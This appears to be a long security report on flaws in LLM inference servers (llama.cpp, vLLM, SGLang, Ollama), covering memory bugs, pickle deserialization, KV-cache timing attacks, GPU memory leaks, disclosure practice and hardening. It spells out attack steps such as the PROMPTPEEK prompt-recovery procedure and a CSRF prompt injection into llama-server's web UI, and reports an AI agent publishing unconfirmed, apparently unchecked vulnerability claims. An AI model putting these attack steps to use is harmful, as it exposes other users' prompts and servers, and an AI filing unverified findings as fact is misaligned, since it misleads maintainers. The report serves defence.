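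Programmers tend to treat such a group of machines as a single computer, whose parts don't need passwords to communicate with each other. Ferris makes a similar point about vLLM, whose early users were mostly researchers running models on their own premises. Speed is another reason, since encrypting every exchange takes time. This explains the lack of encryption better than the lack of a login, because a machine could prove its identity once, when it connects.

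### llama.cpp's RPC server

llama.cpp's remote procedure call (RPC) server lets a copy of llama.cpp on another machine, the client, use its memory and processor. The client describes each tensor in a calculation, including where its data lies in the server's memory and which buffer, or reserved block of memory, it belongs to. The server is supposed to check that the data lies inside that buffer.

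According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159*, the server skipped all these checks if the buffer field was 0, which the programmers presumably meant to mark a tensor that had no buffer yet. By setting the field to 0, an attacker could read or write anywhere in the program's memory. Other RPC commands return the addresses of buffers, so the attacker could also learn the memory layout and run code. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29570* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.8, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) notes that a working demonstration exists and that the attack could be automated. Build b8492 fixed the flaw.

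A similar flaw appeared later in the same server. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) reports that when a client asked the server to copy data into a tensor with no elements, the server wrote to the address the client had given, which could lie before the start of the buffer. A check based on the tensor's size probably missed this because an empty tensor needs no memory. The flaw affects builds from b11450 up to, but not including, b12658, so an operator who had updated to fix the first flaw could have installed the second.

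In both cases, a value meaning "nothing here" let the request past the check. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* describes a less severe flaw in the function that had accepted the 0. A tensor with unexpected dimensions made the server stop itself. GitHub closed the report automatically because nobody had responded.

### How one habit spread from project to project

ZeroMQ is a library for sending messages between programs. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and unpacks it with pickle. If a program uses this function on a connection that requires no login, anyone who can reach that connection can run commands on the program's machine with a single message.

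Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that the company's researchers found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in several other programs. The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings in November and gives two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. Meta's developers replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data. Modular's developers switched their Max Server to msgpack, a compact format that also holds only data. NVIDIA's developers kept pickle in TensorRT-LLM but added to each message a code that only holders of a shared secret can compute. Oligo Security calls SGLang's fixes incomplete and says Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve had none.

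The name ShadowMQ refers to how the flaw spread. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server's developers borrowed from both. This is good evidence of copying among those three. Oligo Security gives no such evidence for Llama Stack or TensorRT-LLM, whose programmers may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. It recognised them by ZeroMQ's opening bytes, which are the same for every program that uses the library, so the number of exposed model servers among them is unknown.

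More cases of the same mistake appeared after the report. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) records it in KTransformers, NVD's *CVE-2026-76850* in LMDeploy, and The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) in LMCache, which lets servers share KV caches. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) describes it in LightLLM, though without ZeroMQ. Orca Security and CERT/CC reported it in two parts of SGLang, and CERT/CC later found it in a third.

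| Program | What the link is for | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang (CVE-2026-3059) | Sending jobs to image and video models | Any machine on the network, once the feature is on |
| SGLang (CVE-2026-14890) | Backing up parts of a model that spans machines | Any machine on the network, once the feature is on |
| KTransformers | Sending requests to the scheduler | Any machine on the network, in one of its modes |
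| LightLLM | Connecting machines that read prompts with those that generate answers | Anyone who can reach the main machine |
| LMDeploy | Telling another machine to free its cache | The server itself connects to an address it receives |
| LMCache | Sharing KV caches | Only the same machine, unless the operator changes the address |

Most of these links exist only if the operator turns on a particular feature. According to Orca Security, a text-only SGLang server with default settings doesn't open the link used by CVE-2026-3059. Someone who runs one model on one computer will rarely have any of these links.

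### What a warning about trusted networks can do

vLLM's *Security* warns that all communication between machines is insecure by default and that operators must put the machines on an isolated network. llama.cpp's security policy likewise tells operators to keep the RPC server off untrusted networks. Oligo Security counts vLLM's ShadowMQ flaw as fixed, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) quotes the maintainers' decision not to repair it. The flaw affected only an older engine that was already off by default, and the maintainers told anyone still using that engine across several machines to secure the network.

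This is a reasonable requirement for a data centre. The owner can connect the machines through dedicated equipment, and a login would add little protection against an intruder who already controls one machine and can read the secret stored on it.

The warning is much less convincing when operators can follow it and the software still leaves the link open. One of vLLM's links was meant for a private network, and operators could set the private address it used, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* reports that PyTorch listened on all interfaces. SGLang had a setting for the address of its link to image and video models, but Orca Security found that the code ignored it. CERT/CC says that SGLang's links listened on all interfaces "without user awareness".

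LMCache listens only on loopback by default, which is safe, but a cache shared by several machines must accept connections from other machines. The project's example for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, sets LMCache to listen on every interface. The official container images also run it as root. No fixed version existed when The Hacker News reported the flaw on 7 October 2026.

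Blocking incoming connections doesn't always help either. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-76850* (2026) explains that an ordinary web request to LMDeploy can tell the server which machine to connect to. An attacker can name their own machine, and the server will connect to it and unpack whatever it sends before checking the message type. Anyone who can send such a request therefore doesn't need access to the private network.

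An intruder may only need to connect and listen. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202* describes a vLLM link that broadcast internal request data to any machine that connected, so an intruder could have used an infected laptop on the same network to read what people asked the model.

The network warning is therefore sound advice for operators, but it is a weak reason to leave the links between machines as they are, since some developers have already shown that safer ones are practical. Changing the message format, as Meta and Modular did, removes pickle's ability to run code. That alone would not have protected llama.cpp's RPC server, where the harm came from false memory addresses. NVIDIA's check for a shared secret before unpacking a message would have kept outsiders out in both cases, provided no one else could obtain the secret.

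## Leaks between users who share a server

An authorized user of a model server can sometimes learn what another user typed into it by sending only valid requests. Unlike the heap leak in Ollama, which depended on a missing length check, these leaks occur even when every check works. They happen because the server reuses one user's results to save time for another, or because a graphics card still holds the previous user's data.

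### Why a familiar beginning gets a faster answer

Suppose a lawyer asks the office server to "Draft a letter dismissing Anna Berg". The engine must process every token of the prompt before producing the first word of the answer, and it stores the results in the KV cache. The results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin with the same tokens therefore produce identical cache entries for those tokens, as *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) explains.

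If a colleague later sends "Draft a letter dismissing Anna", the engine can reuse nearly all of its stored results and answers sooner. If the colleague tries "Carl" instead, the engine can reuse its results for the first four words but has to process the name. The longer wait suggests that nobody has recently made the same request about Carl. Security researchers call a leak through response times a timing side channel.

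The match has to start at the first token, so an engine can't reuse results from "Help me translate this sentence" for "Translate this sentence". SGLang stores results token by token by default, while vLLM reuses only complete blocks, often of 16 tokens. On vLLM, a colleague who guesses the name correctly but gets the rest of its block wrong sees no difference.

Ollama automatically reuses the shared beginnings of prompts for as long as the model stays loaded, according to Leanpub's *Prompt Caching*. It has no user accounts, so it can't identify whose prompt it is reusing. A list of settings by 1995parham-learning describes OLLAMA_MULTIUSER_CACHE only as a way to make caching work better for several people, although the name suggests that it separates users.

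*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) cites tests in which a cached request took 22% of the normal time on vLLM and 9.3% on llama.cpp.

### How PROMPTPEEK rebuilds a prompt

In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present PROMPTPEEK, an attack that recovers another user's prompt one token at a time. It doesn't need precise timing because SGLang, its target, then served the waiting request with the longest cache match first by default, so a request with a correct guess moved ahead of the others.

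In their example, the victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has already recovered "Imagine you are".

1. A language model on the attacker's own computer suggests likely next tokens, such as "a", "an" and "the". It also picks a very unlikely one, "%", to use as filler.
2. The attacker sends a batch of filler requests ("Imagine you are %"), then the guesses, then more filler. The first batch keeps the server busy, so everything after it has to queue. It also puts the filler text in the cache.
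3. The server sorts the queue. The filler requests match four cached tokens, and so does "Imagine you are an", thanks to the victim. The wrong guesses match only three.
4. The answer to "an" arrives before the last filler answers, and the wrong guesses come after them. The attacker adds "an" to the recovered text and starts again.

The attacker needs only an ordinary account, but the server has to share its cache between users and accept a great many requests. The attacker's model must also split text into tokens the same way the server's does, which is easy to arrange because developers usually publish their models' tokenizers.

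Wu and colleagues tested PROMPTPEEK on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They report average success rates of 99% for an attacker who knows the template and wants the user's input, 98% for one who knows the input and wants the template, and 95% for one who knows nothing about the prompt. These rates count partly recovered prompts as successes, and the share recovered in full is sometimes much lower.

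| Kind of prompt | Recovered in full, nothing known | Guesses per prompt | Recovered in full, template known | Guesses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with blanks | 56 of 180 (31%) | 4,843 | 170 of 180 (94%) | 3,115 |
| Role for the model to play | 120 of 153 (78%) | 1,502 | 151 of 153 (99%) | 1,234 |
| Single instruction | 899 of 1,000 (90%) | 2,183 | 997 of 1,000 (99.7%) | 948 |

These counts exclude filler requests. The test server handled 16 requests at once, and the attacker needs to send more than 16 filler requests both before and after each guess or batch of guesses. With 17 on each side of a single guess, 2,183 guesses would take more than 76,000 requests. Batching would reduce the total, but an administrator who looked at the traffic would almost certainly notice the attack.

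More than 90% of the tokens took fewer than ten guesses, and a few unusual ones account for many of the guesses. The token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. Knowing the template also let the researchers recover a user's sex, age, weight and height from a fitness prompt in 60 guesses.

PROMPTPEEK worked consistently with up to about 200 users who each sent 40 requests every three hours. Beyond that, new prompts pushed the victim's prompts out of the cache too soon. A typical office has far fewer users, so this limit would rarely protect it.

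The queue trick no longer works on a default SGLang server. SGLang's documentation now lists first come, first served as the default, although operators can still choose the old rule. Elsewhere, the attacker has to measure response times.

### When the time difference is readable

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* describes an attack that leaks information between users who share a server. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) put its success rate at 89%, with about 113 requests per token, in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*.

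The advisory reproduced in Corgea's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* gives laboratory scores for how well response times distinguish cached from uncached text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A match of eight tokens scored 0.99. A match of one token scored 0.571, which is barely better than chance, though the advisory calls it reasonably distinguishable. An eight-token match is detectable only if cache blocks are no longer than eight tokens, so the 0.99 score doesn't apply to a server with 16-token blocks.

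Abu Bakar repeated the measurement on a vLLM server while real users were on it, and the score was only 0.650. The server responded faster to cached text in 79% of comparisons. With two more clients sending requests continuously, that fell to 63%. Abu Bakar found the same drop on a model spread over two machines.

Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, found that the gap grows with shared text length and model size, and shrinks on faster graphics cards. Heavy traffic hides it almost completely.

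An attacker can't average out the noise just by repeating a guess, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache and makes the second fast whether or not the victim ever typed those words.

### Separate caches and their cost

In *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity of the time difference in vLLM as 2.6 (low) and says that version 0.9.0 contains a patch. However, Pennas and colleagues describe the developers' response as an optional setting, and vLLM still shares its cache among all users by default. Abu Bakar's measurements come from a later version, 0.28.0. An operator who read the entry and updated could wrongly believe that the leak was closed.

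The cache_salt setting lets a request carry an extra value that vLLM mixes into the first block's fingerprint. Each block's fingerprint depends on the one before it, so requests with different salts share no cached blocks. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* suggests using the same salt for people who trust each other, such as members of a personnel department.

The salt has to be secret. If an office used staff names as salts, a colleague could send the lawyer's name as the salt and search the lawyer's cache. A gateway would prevent this by replacing any salt the client sends with a long random value for each user.

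vLLM's documentation says the setting protects users "without compromising performance". That is true only if users rarely share beginnings. Chu and colleagues found that separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3 to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3 to 38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

Separate caches also use more memory. Wu and colleagues estimate that a cache takes roughly 1 MB per token. At that size, if 20 employees use the same 1,000-token system prompt, separate copies need about 20 GB instead of the 1 GB for a shared copy. Many newer models need much less per token, and a server that runs short of memory can delete a copy and recompute it later.

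Researchers have tried to keep some of the cache sharing between users. Chu and colleagues' SafeKV, built on SGLang, checks for personal information and shares only text that seems harmless. It can miss indirect clues, such as "I pick up insulin weekly". Pennas and colleagues' modified vLLM instead tracks which users reuse cached text, regardless of its meaning. Once a second user has reused the beginning of a cached text, the system stops other users from reusing anything beyond that point. It cut waiting times by up to 30% compared with separate caches, but it can't stop an attacker whose first guess is right.

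In tests by Pennas and colleagues, both systems left 3 to 4% of prompts unprotected. The researchers recommend full separation where security has to be absolute. Full separation is also the better choice for an office with a few dozen users and a mid-sized model, because it adds a delay of only a few percent.

Commercial services had the same problem. An audit of 17 providers in late 2024, summarised in *From Models to Services* (2026), found that eight of them cached prompts and seven of those shared the cache between users. A default vLLM server shares its cache among all users. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI now separates caches by organisation, and Anthropic separates them by workspace within an organisation. But two people in the same OpenAI organisation still share a cache, so moving to the cloud wouldn't necessarily isolate their prompts from each other.

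### What a colleague could find out

An office server often handles few requests, which makes timing differences easier to measure. vLLM also sets no time limit on cached results, so those from an afternoon prompt may still be in memory that evening if few people have used the server since. Ollama clears them when it unloads the model, normally after five idle minutes.

A colleague is still unlikely to rebuild a whole prompt, because that would take a purpose-built program and thousands of requests, all sent from inside the company. If the lawyer's message included passages from a contract, the colleague would have to guess them word for word.

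Checking a specific suspicion is much more realistic. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows which template a coworker uses can recognise that person's prompts. A colleague with the firm's standard dismissal request and a list of 30 employees needs only 30 guesses, plus some practice runs to learn what a fast answer looks like. Given the error rates on Abu Bakar's server, the result would hint at who is about to be dismissed rather than prove it, but even that is a serious leak.

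On an Ollama server without a login, the same colleague could do more harm with less effort by rewriting the model's chat template.

### Numbers left on the graphics card

A graphics card runs many short programs one after another. Each can use local memory, a small, fast store inside the card's processor. If nothing clears that memory between programs, the next program can read what the previous one left there, even if the two belong to different users.

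Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes using this flaw, CVE-2023-4969, to follow another user's chat. The victim ran a 7-billion-parameter model in llama.cpp on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. The attacker's program, running on the same card, repeatedly copied whatever it found in local memory, about 5.5 MB each time. This added up to about 181 MB per query over the model's 33 or so layers.

Around 80 MB of this was fragments of the model's weights, which were enough to identify the model. The attacker could then download the same model. The input to the model's last layer fits entirely in local memory, so the attacker copied it, reran that layer's calculation and obtained the next token of the answer. The stolen text had some repeated, missing or wrong words but was easy to follow.

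The researchers had replaced one of llama.cpp's multiplication routines with their own, which kept that input in local memory in one piece. They say a more complicated attack would work without the change, but they didn't demonstrate one. The experiment therefore proves that the card leaked, but is weaker evidence about unmodified llama.cpp.

| Maker | Affected? | Situation in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
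| AMD | Yes | No fix yet |
| Apple | Yes | Fixed in M3 and A17 chips; a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | Some chips, according to Google | Fixed in a software release of December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | No, according to the makers | No fix needed |
| Intel | No leak in the test | No reply from Intel |

Owners of affected hardware should check the maker's current security notices, because much may have changed since then. In principle, the fix is simply for the card to clear local memory before any other program can start. One set of AMD drivers used a separate program to clear it, but an attacker's program could run before that one did.

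The attacker has to run a program on the same graphics card while the victim is using it. Colleagues who only send prompts can't do that, so this attack is very unlikely in an office whose shared server has an NVIDIA card. It is more realistic in the university department described earlier if the shared machine has an affected card, because every researcher has an account on it. Putting each researcher in a separate container wouldn't help, since Trail of Bits also observed the leak between Docker containers.

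## How flaws are found, reported and repaired

Outside researchers found most of the flaws described so far. They usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developers privately, wait for a fix, and publish the details once users can install it. Somebody also has to obtain a CVE number for the flaw, because administrators and their scanning tools rely on these numbers to learn which versions are unsafe. Four cases from 2026 show how this process can go wrong even when the flaw is easy to fix.

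### A fix that nobody announced

Ollama's developers repaired Bleeding Llama, the memory leak in the quantisation code, fairly quickly. According to its own timeline, Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026. On 25 February the developers acknowledged the report and shared a fix, which Cyera's researcher confirmed.

The fix took 23 days, and the CVE came out 65 days after that. Ollama's developers asked the researcher to apply for a CVE number. The researcher applied on 2 March to MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, but still had no result by 26 April. Cyera then turned to Echo, a company that can also assign CVE numbers, and got one within two days. Cyera says the CVE came out on 1 May, although the official record is dated 4 May.

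For those nine weeks, users had no particular reason to install the update quickly. The researcher had warned Ollama's developers on 26 February that users wouldn't recognise it as urgent unless the developers labelled it a security fix. Administrators who must test every update before installing it will sensibly postpone one whose release notes don't mention security.

A typical vulnerability scanner reads a program's version number and looks it up in a database built largely from CVE records. It doesn't examine the code for mistakes, so without a record for Bleeding Llama, it had nothing to report about a server running version 0.17.0.

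Ollama's source code is public, so even without an announcement an attacker can compare two versions and work out why the programmers added a length check. Announcing a flaw does alert attackers as well as users, so silence may be reasonable for a few days while people update, but nine weeks of it makes little sense because most users don't know the update is urgent.

Ventuzelo and Benazzouz had similar trouble with Ollama. They found seven flaws between October 2024 and February 2025 and reported them through Huntr, a website that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. Several reports waited months for an assessment, and some of the fixes were incomplete or unannounced. One report from December 2024 demonstrated a way to steal registry tokens. Another company's AI code scanner later produced the same demonstration, and that company's submission received the CVE.

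### A warning that missed the fix

In April CERT/CC warned that CVE-2026-5757 had no patch, although Ollama 0.17.1 had almost certainly fixed it. CERT/CC had notified Ollama's developers a week after Cyera did, got no answer, and published its warning 72 days after notifying them.

The delay in the Bleeding Llama case probably contributed to this mistake. On 22 April no CVE record yet linked the February release to a memory leak, so CERT/CC couldn't have found the fix by searching the catalogue.

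Publishing without a patch was defensible because operators could at least protect themselves. CERT/CC advised them to restrict or disable model uploads and to accept only models from trusted sources. That is good advice for a server with no fix, but here it meant giving up a useful feature when an update would have been enough.

### Cyera and llama.cpp's maintainers

Tokarev and Itach reported the first of their ten llama.cpp flaws on 13 July 2025, and the maintainers closed the report in January 2026 without a fix. The maintainers had replaced the Android sample three weeks before they received the reports about it, and they closed those reports the day they arrived. Around April, Tokarev and Itach reported the flaws in llama-server's option to unload idle models. The maintainers closed that report around May, also without a fix.

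MITRE had not assigned CVE numbers after months of requests, so the researchers went to VulnCheck, which reserved them on 7 May. The researchers published their findings in August, almost 13 months after the first report. Their patches for the unfixed flaws help only people who compile llama.cpp themselves and are willing to trust changes the maintainers haven't accepted.

The CVE records also leave out some affected builds. The descriptions of five of Cyera's flaws end at build b9058 or b9060, but Tokarev and Itach found five flaws unpatched in b9445. A scanner that relied on these ranges would wrongly clear the later build. Debian's *llama.cpp*, a status page for the Linux distribution's package, still listed the five flaws from those records as open in late November. Debian's security tracker had marked them "undetermined" in October, so the listing doesn't prove that the current version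 has them.

The maintainers' side of this starts with their security policy. The table summarises the version llama.cpp had in early 2026.

| Where the problem is | Does it count as a vulnerability? |
|---|---|
| The engine, the ggml library and the Python tools for GGUF | Yes |
| llama-server | Yes, with the exceptions below |
| llama-server's web interface and experimental features | No |
| llama-server features not recommended for untrusted environments | No |
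| Bugs that only let someone make llama-server unavailable | No |
| Sample programs | No, because the list of covered code leaves them out |
| Risks the policy tells operators to manage, such as running untrusted models without a sandbox | No |

A reporter has to supply a working demonstration and give the volunteers at least 90 days. The volunteers accept reports written with help from AI, but not reports written entirely by AI.

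These limits are easier to understand given the reports volunteers receive. Of the 16 open flaws on Debian's November page, nine appear only to crash the program or make a request fail, and four of those nine are in a folder the policy doesn't cover. If volunteers treated every such report as an emergency, they would have little time for the serious ones.

In January 2026 the maintainers adopted a change to "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". Its author, ngxson (2026), argued that the security programme for llama-server should cover only servers on public networks, because some features are mainly for people who run it as a desktop program. The distinction is sensible, but the same policy tells operators not to use llama-server on an untrusted network at all, so the programme concentrates on a use that the maintainers advise against.

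The maintainers closed the report on idle models, but Tokarev and Itach don't give the maintainers' reasons. Scope doesn't obviously explain the decision, since the flaw is in llama-server and may allow more than a crash.

By July 2026, the private route for reports had apparently closed. *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation*, a researcher's account of a crash in the GGUF loader, quotes a notice saying that "emails will be ignored" and that patches should be submitted as public proposals. The researcher planned to use Huntr instead.

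In *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, Corona (2026) publicly reported another flaw that month, citing the project's instructions. A malicious link could make the web interface send the model any message the attacker chose. If the operator had enabled tools and the user had allowed them to run without confirmation, the message could lead to commands running on the machine. The report is weak evidence of a new policy, though, because the maintainers already wanted public reports about the web interface.

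When a project stops accepting private reports of security flaws, its maintainers have less work, but attackers can learn of a serious flaw before users have a fix. Under vLLM's security policy, reporters still use a private form, and a team sorts the reports by severity.

### An AI audit published on the same day

On 15 May 2026 someone reported six supposed flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF readers on a public security mailing list. According to the advisory, Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research, had found them that day in an automated audit. The advisory's timeline lists no contact with the maintainers, and Openwall's archive of the list shows no reply.

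| Claimed flaw | Agent's rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No upper limit on the alignment value | Critical | The test file contains an error that should make the loader reject it before the relevant check |
| Text and lists may be too large | High | The advisory mentions an existing check against the bytes left in the file |
| The Python reader doesn't limit a tensor's number of dimensions | High | The July write-up mentions a report of the same missing check |
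| Unsafe conversion between number types | Medium | The advisory calls the problem theoretical |
| The reader accepts unknown value types | Medium | The advisory says later code rejects unknown types but claims an exception for arrays |
| Possible division by zero | Medium | The advisory says a check partly exists |

Neither the maintainers nor any CVE record clearly confirms any of the six flaws. The missing limit in the Python reader has the best support, but the report mentioned in July could be based on the same audit. That flaw would affect tools that inspect or convert models, not llama-server.

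The closest official entry is OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026), which describes an internal check in the GGUF reader that stops the program. It covers builds up to b5693, which are much older than the May 2026 code, and matches none of the six descriptions. Its severity rating lists a high impact on confidentiality and none on availability, the reverse of what one would expect from a crash.

Some of the agent's claims may still be right, but the maintainers require a working demonstration, and the one for the only "critical" flaw doesn't appear to work. A person who ran it before posting would probably have noticed. Reports made with AI can still be useful. Jeremy Brown also used AI to find CVE-2026-5757, which describes a real missing check.

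### NVIDIA's audit before Pwn2Own 2025

When the organisers of Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 announced Triton and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit as targets, NVIDIA assigned four engineers to examine both. They found more than 20 flaws before the contest, according to Ventuzelo and Benazzouz.

Trend Micro, the security company that runs Pwn2Own, counted nine attempts on Triton, eight of them successful. Only one used a flaw that NVIDIA didn't know about. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz list seven attempts and five successes, but they too count only one entry as new.

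This is good evidence that the engineers looked in the right places, but it doesn't show that users were safe, because the attacks worked. In *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, Childs (2025) describes the flaw in one entry as known to NVIDIA "but not patched yet". An attacker who found the same flaw could have used it on real servers.

The fixes came in August and September. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* reports that the August update repaired 17 flaws, three of which an attacker could combine to take over a server. NVIDIA also published CVEs for the flaws it fixed, so scanners could identify old versions. Volunteers can't easily match an audit by four engineers, but publishing a security notice with each fix takes much less work.

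### The AI targets at Pwn2Own 2026

The 2026 contest ran from 14 to 16 May, the same week as the Hermes Agent audit. The table combines the results for software that runs or supports models from *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) and Childs's report the next day. It leaves out coding assistants.

| Program | Attempts | Successful | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 3 | 3 | $65,750 |
| LM Studio | 2 | 2 | $60,000 |
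| Ollama | 1 | 1 | $28,000 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 3 | 2 | $75,000 |
| NVIDIA Megatron Bridge, which converts models | 4 | 4 | $42,500 |
| Chroma, a database for document search | 1 | 1 | $20,000 |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | 1 | 0 | $0 |

Thirteen of 15 attempts succeeded, although some used flaws that were already known. Teams spend weeks preparing and can withdraw if they aren't ready, so the high success rate doesn't mean that most attacks on these programs work. Across all categories, the contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws, according to Childs.

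Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) describes how a team combined two flaws, one of them known but still unpatched, to gain access to the machine running Ollama. It also reports that Ollama changes so often that an update can break an attack after weeks of work, as happened to two teams in 2025. Frequent releases therefore give users some protection, but only if they install them.

Trend Micro generalizes too broadly when it blames every successful attack on an AI product on misplaced trust in outside tools or protocols. The attack on Chroma combined an integer overflow with a timing error, and one on the Container Toolkit exploited a use-after-free bug. Trend Micro's staff also didn't see every team explain its attack.

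Most contestants used AI, and those who used it to look for flaws reported many false alarms. The contest filters these out by requiring attacks to work on stage, but the Hermes Agent audit had no such test.

### What 929 ordinary bugs suggest about testing

Developers with limited time need to know where to look for bugs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 929 bugs in llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM for *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*. They sampled bug reports that developers had closed by December 2024, removed those that didn't describe actual bugs, and spent more than 500 hours classifying the rest. They found 28 root causes and sorted them into five groups.

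| Group | Cases | Share | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 432 | 41% | An algorithm implemented incorrectly (184) |
| Environment | 301 | 29% | Incompatibility with particular hardware or its software (138) |
| Configuration | 242 | 23% | Settings that fail alone or in combination (105) |
| Input and output | 41 | 4% | Text split into the wrong tokens (12) |
| Resources | 37 | 4% | Memory or other resources allocated incorrectly (14) |

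The cases add up to more than 929 because some bugs had several causes.

These are mostly ordinary bugs, and how common each type is doesn't show how dangerous it is. Researchers often report security flaws privately, so a sample of public reports will miss many of them. Only four cases involved releasing resources incorrectly, but mistakes of that kind include the use-after-free flaws in llama-server.

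Developers need to test combinations of settings, hardware and simultaneous requests, because testing one feature at a time misses faults like the idle-model flaws in llama-server.

Tests also need to look for more than crashes, because about 35% of the bugs didn't cause one. To detect wrong answers, Liu and colleagues suggest checking for garbled characters, meaningless text, repetition, unusual length, and answers that change when they shouldn't. They tried these checks on llama.cpp with automatically generated combinations of settings and found two new bugs, which the project's developers confirmed and fixed.

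Model conversion needs similar checks. Of the 132 conversion bugs, 22 produced an incomplete or incorrect file, eight of them without any warning. In one case, llama.cpp accepted a broken model file and wrote a new one without reporting an error. The study didn't include Ollama, but Bleeding Llama worked in much the same way. A test that checked whether Ollama's converter rejected a file with missing data would have caught it.

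## How to protect a model server

Suppose a law firm runs Ollama on a Linux machine in its office for 50 employees. Most of them use it through Open WebUI on the same machine, and a few have programs on their laptops that call Ollama's API directly. Somebody set Ollama to listen on 0.0.0.0 so that the laptops could reach it, and set the office router to forward port 11434 so that staff could also connect from home. Anyone on the internet can now do anything through the API that the firm's administrator can.

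The firm can add six protections, listed here roughly from most to least effective. Official guidance covers most of them. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, CISA and agencies in four other countries, is for organisations that run AI systems somebody else developed. It is mainly for high-value targets, and some of its advice, such as requiring two people for any access to the weights, makes little sense for a firm whose model anyone can download.

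### Listening only where needed

The firm should first remove the router's forwarding rule to cut off scanners on the internet. Strangers found Lenhard's decoys within five hours, so this shouldn't wait for the other measures. Staff at home can connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that admits only the firm's own users.

Next, the firm should set Ollama back to 127.0.0.1. Open WebUI still works because it runs on the same machine, and the laptops can connect through a proxy. If the proxy runs on a separate machine, Ollama has to listen on a private address, and centron recommends that the machine with the graphics card accept connections only from the proxy's address.

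If Ollama runs in Docker, the firm has to publish its port on 127.0.0.1 only. Blocking the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, doesn't help because, as Cornelißen points out, Docker routes its traffic past ufw. centron's checklist tests the firewall by listing ufw's rules, so a server in a container could pass that test with its port open to the whole office. The firm also needs Docker 28.0.0 or later, because in earlier versions machines on the same local network segment could reach even a port published on 127.0.0.1.

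The administrator can check the result by requesting the model list from a different network, such as a phone's mobile connection with the VPN off. If a list comes back, even an empty one, the server is open. A timeout suggests that the server is closed but doesn't prove it, because the server may still be reachable over IPv6 (the newer form of internet address), on another port or through a forgotten tunnel.

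These changes keep out strangers on the internet, including those who want free computing power, but they don't restrict anyone who has a legitimate way in. With only a VPN, for instance, all 50 employees, and anyone who infects one of their laptops, would still have full control of the models.

### A proxy that requires a login

A reverse proxy is a program that receives requests on behalf of another server. It can check each caller's username and password, forward the request to Ollama if they are correct, and otherwise return an error. Under the NSA guidance, operators should require a login on any API they expose. Like Ollama, Intel's OpenVINO Model Server has no built-in access restrictions, and OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* also recommends using a reverse proxy to control access.

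The Nginx example in Ollama's FAQ only forwards requests, so the firm has to add the login itself. The example also replaces the Host header with localhost:11434. Ollama's defence against DNS rebinding needs the original header, so it doesn't work for requests that come through the proxy. The login makes up for this, because a browser doesn't send its saved password for the firm's proxy to the attacker's domain. Requests from a hostile page therefore arrive without one.

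Each employee should have a separate account. If employees share one password, the log can't show who sent a request, and the firm has to change the password on every laptop whenever someone leaves.

The login stops guests on the wi-fi and hijacked devices in the office. Someone with an account on the server can still bypass the proxy by connecting to Ollama over loopback, so only administrators should have accounts there. An attacker who infects a laptop may find the password on it. The login also does not protect against a malicious model file that an authorised employee loads in good faith.

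### Blocking administrative endpoints

Most employees only need to chat and see which models are available. The proxy can allow those operations and reject everything else, while administrators manage models directly on the server. The NSA advises operators to distinguish between users and administrators, and to require a second proof of identity from administrators.

A list of permitted endpoints is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because an update may add an endpoint that the forbidden list doesn't include. vLLM's security guide also recommends a permitted list at the proxy, because vLLM's API key leaves many sensitive endpoints unprotected. The key now covers four groups of paths, but about 20 endpoints still accept requests without it, including one that can replace the model's weights.

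This protection would have stopped an ordinary user at the law firm from carrying out the Bleeding Llama attack, which depends on uploading a file and calling create and push. Blocking push alone would be a mistake, because create would still write other people's prompts to the disk. The same rule prevents malware on a laptop from deleting models, stealing a fine-tuned one or rewriting a chat template.

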